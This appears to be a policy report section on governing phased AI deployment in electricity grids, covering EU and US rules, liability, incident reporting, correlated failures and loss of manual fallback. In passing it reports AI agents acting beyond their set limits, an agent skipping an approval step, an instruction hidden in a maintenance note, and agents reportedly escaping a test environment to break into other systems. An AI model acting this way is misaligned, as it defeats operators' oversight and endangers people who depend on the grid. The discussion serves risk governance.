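### Duties, tests and dates

For a high-risk system, the Act divides the duties between a provider, usually the vendor, and a deployer, here the utility. The provider has to manage the system's risks, document the system and make it log events automatically. It must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The deployer has to put competent, trained people in charge, follow the provider's instructions, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

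A utility that uses the sample gate should keep its logs longer than the legal minimum of six months. The gate requires 200 clean days, and six months is only about 183, so a utility that deleted logs at the legal minimum would lose its earliest ones before reaching the gate.

No outside body has to approve an AI system for infrastructure before it goes on sale. The provider assesses its own product, and national authorities can investigate later and order it off the market. The European Union has given its AI Office sole supervision of many systems built on their maker's own general-purpose model, but left infrastructure systems to the national authorities.

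Testing a high-risk AI system can require stricter approval than selling it. A provider that wants to test one in real conditions before selling it needs a national authority to approve the plan, although in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, a condition that suits shadow and advisory mode better than automatic control, where a decision could cause a blackout that nobody can reverse.

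The provider can also join a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which it agrees a test plan with the authorities. The plan may include tests in real conditions. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other member states. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of machinery and some other regulated products outside a sandbox. Under the same article, public bodies that manage the infrastructure involved are to remove practical obstacles to those tests.

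Infrastructure systems must meet the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the Act originally required. AI in regulated products such as lifts has until 2 August 2028. A system already in service by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private utility can therefore avoid the duties by deploying early and leaving the design alone, neither of which is good practice under a phased approach.

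Giving a system more authority can also change who is legally responsible for it. If a utility turns an advisory tool that wasn't high-risk into a high-risk control system, the utility becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply technical documents, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But a vendor can avoid these obligations by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A buyer should check for such a statement before the advisory phase begins, because by the end of that phase it may depend on a product it can't move into a control role.

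### Binding rules and voluntary guidance in the United States

The binding rules for the US power grid apply to the company, largely regardless of what kind of software it uses. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and can enforce them with fines. The standards cover the high-voltage grid and require, for example, certified operators in the main control rooms and documented approval of changes to critical grid computers. State commissions are the main regulators of neighbourhood feeders, like those in the voltage example, and also decide what private utilities may charge.

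In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, but the rule that puts it into effect is still unfinished. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. The rule would require infrastructure companies to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. It is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

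Guidance on AI itself is voluntary. In their April 2026 concept note, Sheh and Stanley promise a profile to help infrastructure operators explain their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. The note lists needs such as predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, which means losing performance gradually instead of all at once. NIST had apparently not published a draft of the profile by early December. Other voluntary documents have appeared in the meantime. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) is a draft revision of its 2023 guide, and the energy department published a cloud security profile on 1 December, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026).

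EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page describes a planned method for assessing an AI system before it enters a utility's daily work, the closest thing utilities have to a shared checkpoint. It distinguishes four levels of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. The first three correspond roughly to advisory mode, human-approved control and bounded automatic control. EPRI will also sort uses into tiers, with stronger safeguards for systems that can do more harm, reach more equipment or change settings.

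Each important use would have a risk file covering the system's purpose, data, limits, test results, monitoring, incidents and the events that trigger reassessment. EPRI wants separate evidence from the vendor and the utility, because a sound product can still be unsafe with the wrong permissions or untrained staff. For example, a test report for the battery software wouldn't show that a utility had wired its controller correctly.

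The method isn't ready for use. EPRI plans to publish version 1.0 in the second year of the project and the full toolkit in 2028. Founding members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year for two years, depending on their size, and contribute about 80 hours of expert time.

### When the AI system is the source of the incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. The document calls these events "SI control incidents" because US agencies now often write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. According to the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. Examples include moving physical equipment without authorisation. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

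The document is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but a utility could use much of it. Before restarting an agent, the organisation should rebuild it from a verified version, check that its monitors and shutdown controls work, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Someone then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. In a phased deployment, these steps would serve as the gate for restoring a demoted agent. The document also calls for automatically pausing similar agents, so a utility would need fallbacks that can take over at all its sites at once.

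MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident guide and may add a part on malfunctions and unintended actions, but has set no deadlines.

The table compares how European and US rules apply as a system gains authority. The phases are not legal categories, so the European entries are an interpretation.

| Phase | EU, if the system is high-risk | US high-voltage grid | Who can say no |
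|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Few duties | No AI-specific rule | The utility's engineers and budget holders |
| Shadow mode | Probably a real-world test, with an approved plan | Security rules for connections to critical grid computers | The national authority in the EU; the utility's security staff |
| Advisory mode and human-approved control | Provider's self-assessment, human oversight and logs | A certified operator decides | The operator, for each action |
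| Bounded automatic control | As above, possibly with the utility as provider | The company answers for breaches of the standards | The utility's managers; a state commission can refuse the cost |
| Wider domain | A new self-assessment if the system changes substantially | As above | As above |

Neither set of rules generally requires a public authority to approve the step from human approval to automatic control. The independent assessor in the sample gate has a veto only because the company chose to give it one.

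### Stricter and looser models

Australia requires phased deployment, but only for government bodies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* says agencies "must" apply strategies for phased roll-out and check that the whole system is ready. It suggests sending some traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. This works for a benefits website, where each request is separate. A grid operator can't divide one power flow between two controllers, but it could assign each controller different feeders or alternate days, as in the cooling trials. The agency also wants staff to understand automatic model updates and know whether they can disable them.

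Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has published guidance on good practice with AI. The guidance adds no new legal duties, but companies still have to meet their existing licence conditions, whatever software they use.

Nuclear power offers a stricter model. In a 2024 joint paper on AI, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators considered both how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it failed. The paper creates no new rules, but nuclear operators already need a safety case, which is a documented argument that the plant is safe. They may also need the regulator's agreement before making important changes. Applying these requirements to every demand forecast would be wasteful, but they better suit a regional dispatcher, whose failure could also harm people who have no say in whether it is installed.

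### One wrong switching action

Suppose a utility's AI system reads an out-of-date measurement and proposes opening a breaker. An operator approves the action after eight seconds. About 20,000 homes and a food factory lose power for three hours, and the factory loses €2 million of stock. A vendor supplied the system and built it on another company's language model.

An internal inquiry would probably start with the operator, who approved the action. Outsiders would normally claim against the employer, but the operator could still face discipline. Whether discipline is fair depends on what the screen showed. If it didn't show how old the reading was, the operator might not have caught the mistake even with another minute to think.

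After a failure, the regulator would hold the utility responsible, because the utility can't transfer its licence duties to a vendor. Customers might recover little, because US utilities' terms of service often exclude claims for ordinary negligence. After New York's 1977 blackout, the courts found the utility Con Edison grossly negligent. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court rejected a claim from a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs in his building. The landlord was Con Edison's customer for the lighting there, and the court wanted to limit the number of people who could sue.

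The utility could try to recover its losses from the vendor. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, say €300,000, and the utility has to compensate the factory in full, the utility will bear the other €1.7 million. If the utility's terms exclude the factory's claim, the factory will bear the whole loss. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and allow people to claim for injury or damage to private property without proving negligence. They don't cover property used only for business, so they wouldn't help the factory.

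The model developer is the hardest to hold responsible, since it may have no contract with the utility and may not know that its model is switching breakers. For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with fines for breaches. Developers of general-purpose models can't avoid this requirement by releasing a model under an open-source licence. But the agreement covers compliance with the Act and doesn't settle who pays for losses such as food spoiled in an outage.

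The cause of the mistake also affects whether anyone has to report it:

| Cause | October 2026 practices | Pending US reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| The system used an old reading but stayed within its task | Probably not a control incident | Probably not reportable |
| The agent skipped the approval step on its own initiative | A control incident; reporting to NIST and the NSA is voluntary | Unclear |
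| An intruder hid an instruction in a maintenance note | Mainly a cyber incident, because the agent was following an instruction | Reportable if substantial |

The failure in the first row is probably the most common kind, and neither scheme covers it. The pending rule concerns information systems put in jeopardy "without lawful authority", but this system had permission to act. Other US rules require utilities to report large outages, but those reports are about the outage, so they may contain little about the AI.

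The AI Act defines a serious incident more widely, to include malfunctions that cause death, serious injury or serious damage to property. The definition also covers "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, which must be reported within two days. A three-hour blackout might not count as irreversible, but the factory's loss might count as serious damage. These duties apply only if the system is high-risk.

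A utility can settle some of this in the contract before the first live test. It should secure access to the logs, notice of every model update, the vendor's help with investigations and a liability cap that reflects the harm the system could do. If the vendor refuses to raise the cap for automatic control, the utility could keep the system in advisory mode or pay for insurance.

### Who pays, and why pilots stall

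A regulated utility recovers its costs through the prices it charges, but a commission can refuse to let it recover spending it considers imprudent. In the traditional US system, the utility earns a return on its capital investments but recovers running costs without a profit. If the allowed return is 9%, a $10 million control system would earn the utility about $900,000 in its first year. An AI subscription at $1 million a year would earn it nothing, even if it did the same job more cheaply.

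The division of savings can also discourage a sound project. Under the sample gate, three batteries would earn about €720,000 over 200 days, against an expected loss of at most €50,000. If customers receive all the savings but shareholders bear the losses, the utility has no financial reason to proceed. If it keeps 20%, it receives €144,000, which makes the step worth taking. A larger share would give the utility a stronger motive to loosen the limits, so the commission should pay it only if the limits have held.

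Phasing makes the early finances harder because offline tests and shadow mode cost money without saving any. A commission that insists on seeing savings before it approves any spending would therefore block the work needed to show them. It could instead approve the budget one phase at a time, releasing money for the next phase when an independent assessor confirms that the system has passed the gate.

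Power Magazine's *Why AI Pilots Stall Without Operating Discipline* attributes stalled projects partly to funding. Its author, Travis Jones, an executive at the consultancy Logic20/20, writes that more than 80% of North American utilities report using AI but that lasting results haven't followed. Utilities often fund pilots as optional innovation, outside their capital plans and rate cases, so the projects are easy to cut. Pilots may also belong to an innovation team instead of the managers responsible for reliability, and their progress may be measured by the number of models built. PJM's forecasting project, which ended because nobody was responsible for maintaining the model, fits this account.

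Jones gives no figures for how many pilots stall, and his firm's business gives him an interest in the remedy. His warning that projects not designed to scale quickly lose credibility could also push managers to rush through the phases. A pilot that ends because the system failed a gate has served its purpose. The utility should record why each pilot ended, so that a sensible decision not to proceed isn't confused with a loss of funding.

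### Are voluntary frameworks enough?

Supporters of voluntary frameworks can point to SAFERai.power. The trade magazine T&D World reports that more than 25 organisations have joined it, including large utilities, PJM and NERC itself. Ann Rendahl, president of the association of state utility regulators, thinks such work can establish good practice while keeping the public's confidence. Engineers can also revise a voluntary method as soon as a pilot exposes a weakness. Legislation is slower, as the US reporting rule and the delayed European dates show.

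Voluntary guidance can also become compulsory in practice. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), the US government already requires its contractors to follow some NIST security publications. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says regulators and plaintiffs may use another NIST draft to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A utility that ignored the October practices might have them cited against it in court.

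Critics want the government to act before a court case. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) calls for stronger federal oversight after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The article is about AI developers, but oversight of utilities has similar gaps. The United States has thousands of utilities, and the ones least likely to join a voluntary scheme may be those with the fewest engineers to check a vendor's claims. Microsoft and Nvidia are founding members of SAFERai.power, so technology suppliers are helping to design the method that customers may use to assess their products. Their expertise is useful, but their stake in the results is a reason to have independent reviewers too.

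Lawsuits are a weaker threat to utilities than to most companies, because contracts and court rulings block many claims from people who lose power. This weakens the argument that fear of lawsuits will push utilities to follow voluntary standards. Voluntary methods are probably enough for forecasts and advice, where staff can refuse a recommendation and the main challenge is learning how to test the tools. For automatic control that could cut off a hospital or a town, regulators should at least require a tested fallback, a report of every serious failure involving AI, and approval from someone outside the company before the system acts alone.

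## What new risks appear as deployment spreads?

A utility that follows every rule still tests only its own AI system, so it learns little about what will happen once its neighbours install similar ones. If 100 batteries like the sample one all charge at 8 MW in the cheapest hour, they add 800 MW of demand and may overload the lines that serve them, even though each battery passed its gate.

### When many operators adopt AI

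*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, simulates a grid on which some operators have AI and others don't. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, decide how much demand to take on. Each pursues its own payoff but faces a heavy penalty if supply and demand don't match.

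At each step the program picks one operator at random. Unless a communication fault has cut that operator off, it chooses a new plan with this probability:

chance of plan a = exp(T × payoff of a) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available plans

The operator picks the best plan more reliably as T increases, but a poor choice is always possible. In the main experiment, operators with AI could choose any plan, while those without it could choose only plans close to their current one.

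The researchers tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI adopters on each side of the market, running each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. With three on each side, the grid quickly approached its best overall result and stayed fairly stable. With six or more, it improved even faster, but a growing number of runs then slid towards a much worse state.

The slide began with rare bad choices. An operator with a full menu can make a very large mistake, and the next operator may be unable to correct it. If the others can change their output by only 10 MW at a time, undoing a 200 MW mistake takes 20 of their turns. Operators without AI made only small mistakes, so they acted as a buffer. (RAND's popular account puts more weight on their struggle to respond to the AI users' unexpected moves.)

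Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that decided faster, lost its connection less often or picked the best plan more reliably, and none of these changes caused the slide. Restricting the AI operators to nearby plans prevented the slide but reduced performance. The final result was more than 60 times further from the best value than with one or three unrestricted adopters, though only about a fifth as far from it as the bad state.

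This is weak evidence about real grids. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the model they started from, and their version doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures. But it does show how the first few adopters could get good results that don't last. Noticing the change requires knowing how many operators use AI, and RAND recommends that regulators make power companies report any use of it.

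### Ten systems with one fault

Common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of several systems from one shared cause. If ten independent systems each fail on one day in 1,000, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is (1/1,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Even two failures on the same day would occur only about once in 61 years. Ten copies of one model with a shared fault can all fail on the same day:

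| Cause of the failures | Average number of failures in 1,000 days, all ten systems | How often all ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each system | 10 | Practically never |
| 5% shared, 95% separate | 10 | Once in 20,000 days (55 years) |
| Entirely shared | 10 | Once in 1,000 days (under 3 years) |

Each company would record one failure in 1,000 days in all three cases, so no company could see the difference in its own log. The difference would matter to the grid, though. If each system controls 100 MW and the region keeps 300 MW in reserve, the reserve can cover one failure but not ten at once.

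A shared cause can be hard to see in advance because products from two vendors may use the same language model, weather forecast or cloud service. Even a small shared part matters, as the middle row shows.

### The CrowdStrike update

The best-measured recent example is a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which wasn't a failure of AI. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file of rules for detecting attacks. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.

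The company's tests had missed this because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to look it up. Several earlier files had worked for the same reason, so their success was no evidence that a file requiring a specific value would be safe. The July file was the first to require one. The program that checked new files didn't catch the problem because it also assumed there were 21 items. When the software tried to read the missing item, the computer crashed.

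The CrowdStrike update file that caused the outage was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. In the United States alone, airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights and delayed over 11,800, according to a letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024).

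The CrowdStrike outage affected some emergency services more than others. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that 911 callers in Phoenix still got through, and staff wrote down their details by hand. In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls didn't arrive, and police gave out other numbers.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could monitor. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as access to scans and fetal monitoring. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48. The researchers probed hospitals' systems over the internet, so they couldn't determine how many patients were harmed.

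CrowdStrike withdrew the file quickly, but staff had to manually repair each computer that had already crashed. About 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

CrowdStrike has since added checks for the mismatch and now tests every new rule. It also releases rules in stages, first to a small test group and then to larger groups, pausing after each step to look for problems. Customers can choose when and where to install them. If the company had first sent the July file to 0.1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

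TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that such files hadn't gone through the same tests as software updates before the outage. An AI system has a similar gap if its owner tests each new model but lets staff change the prompt or a data feed without testing. The rule that sends a system back to shadow mode after a software update should cover those changes too.

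### Failures that cross sectors

AI systems also depend on services that other companies run. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer, and Waymo eventually paused its service in the area.

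The confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, but it failed when all the cars needed help at once. Suppose staff can answer 15 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises incoming requests to 50 a minute, then after half an hour 1,050 are queued and a new one waits 70 minutes. Human approval in a control room could fail in the same way during a regional emergency. Waymo is now giving its cars more information about outages so that they can act more decisively, which should reduce the backlog but may also mean fewer human checks.

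A longer chain could run from electricity to medicine. The example below is hypothetical:

| Time | What happens | Why no check stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | In a heatwave, an energy system cuts power for two hours to customers who have agreed to this, including a cold store that holds insulin at 5°C | The contract allows the cut |
| 14:00 | The store's temperature readings stop, because its network equipment has lost power too | The supply system keeps using the last reading |
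| 15:30 | The store reaches 8°C, the upper limit for its insulin | The store warmed by 1°C an hour when staff tested it in spring, but now it warms by 2°C an hour |
| 15:45 | The supply system assigns this insulin to four hospitals and sends another depot's delivery elsewhere | Its records still show 5°C |
| Next morning | A pharmacist finds the temperature log and holds back the insulin until the manufacturer says whether it is usable | The other delivery is already 300 km away |

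The energy system kept to its contract and the supply system followed its data, but four hospitals are short of insulin. Either company could prevent this with a simple rule. The supply system could treat any reading more than ten minutes old as missing, or the energy company could exempt cold stores on very hot days. But neither company is likely to think of its rule if it tests its system alone.

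Parts of this chain resemble real incidents. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites social-media reports that hospitals lost the use of networked laboratory fridges, which affected the availability of blood products.

### When the fallback is gone

Success can also make an AI system harder to withdraw. Suppose a company needs ten qualified dispatchers to run its service by hand and has twelve when it introduces AI. Two retire each year, and the company doesn't replace them because the system works well. After two years it has eight dispatchers and saves €320,000 a year, at €80,000 per salary. The gate document still requires a return to manual operation if the system fails, but the company can't sustain that with eight dispatchers, and a new one takes 18 months to train.

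A company can lose backup equipment as well as skills. If an AI dispatcher needs less reserve than the old software, the owner may close a backup power station. The old software would still start, but it could no longer run the grid safely without that station. Relying on one supplier has a similar effect, and van Soest and colleagues list vendor lock-in among the risks of using AI widely in power grids.

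Backup procedures may have to last much longer than a drill. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals forced onto backup procedures by a cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often underprepared for these procedures, which are associated with more medical errors.

Human skills can start to decline before an AI system is deployed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. If young engineers avoid grid control because they think it has no future, a utility may struggle to hire the operators it needs as a fallback, even if it has budgeted for them.

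### Can small steps become irreversible?

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

Phased deployment partly addresses this because it lets an operator learn while AI is still easy to withdraw. But some effects appear only when many operators have adopted AI, as in RAND's simulations, and by then their fallbacks may have deteriorated. At each gate, an operator therefore needs to ask what it can learn from the next phase and how hard that phase would be to undo.

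Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people lose influence over all three. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose business to those that don't, so each handover can make sense to the people who decide on it. The result could be an irreversible loss of human influence that nobody chose, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

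Suppose a region gives AI control of another 5% of its electricity dispatch each year, and every step meets the conditions for expansion. After 12 years, AI controls 60%, although nobody decided whether 60% was acceptable. If the regulator uses AI to check the utilities' systems, this oversight may only shift the public's dependence from the utilities' AI to the regulator's. If both use the same model, they may miss the same faults.

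Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a trend can stall or reverse. The CrowdStrike outage partly supports him, because it led to a congressional hearing and safer releases. But that failure was sudden and obvious, while the slow loss of trained dispatchers may attract no attention. Opposition also can't restore manual control if nobody is left who can operate the system by hand. Jedlička himself counts lock-in among the forces that will shape AI's future.

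Another reply is that dependence isn't always harmful. Telephone companies gave up manual switchboards long ago, and few people would want to pay for a reserve of operators. Dependence is easier to accept when engineers understand the technology, can repair it and can buy it from several suppliers. A utility that relies on one vendor's opaque model meets none of those conditions. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore a good reason to track the total share of a service under AI control, but it doesn't show that every increase brings disaster closer.

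### What protection costs

Using different models limits how many systems one fault can stop. Computers running Linux or macOS weren't affected by the CrowdStrike crash because they didn't use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. But if a region divides 100 batteries equally between two models, each model's safety record grows half as fast. The region also has to pay for two sets of tests.

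Staggered updates are cheaper, but they delay urgent repairs. If a security fix goes to four groups of sites one day apart, the last group stays exposed for three extra days. Staggering also works best for faults that show up quickly. It would have revealed the CrowdStrike fault within minutes, but a fault that appears only in a heatwave could reach every site before summer.

Joint exercises can expose chains of events like the one that spoiled the insulin. The energy company could cut power to the cold store for two hours on a hot day, with the insulin moved out first, while the supply company watches what its system does. If three organisations each assign 20 people for a day, the exercise takes 60 days of staff time. Companies would also have to reveal weaknesses they might prefer to hide from customers.

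Any cap on the share of a service that one system controls should depend on how large a failure the service can absorb. If the grid can cope with a sudden change of 800 MW, no more than 100 of the 8 MW batteries should run the same model. A region that wants 300 batteries would need at least three models that don't share faults, or it could stop at 100. Forgoing the other 200 would give up to €240,000 a day in lost income at the sample battery's €1,200 a day, though the true loss would be smaller because the extra batteries would narrow the price gap they all profit from.

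Maintaining a fallback costs money every year, and it may never seem necessary. Keeping ten dispatchers at €80,000 each costs €800,000 a year, on top of any backup equipment. The utility should subtract these costs from the savings it reports for the AI system, since a project that saves money only if the fallback is removed isn't really reversible. A regulator could let the utility recover the costs from customers if its staff run the service without AI for a full week each year. The system shouldn't gain more authority until they can do this.
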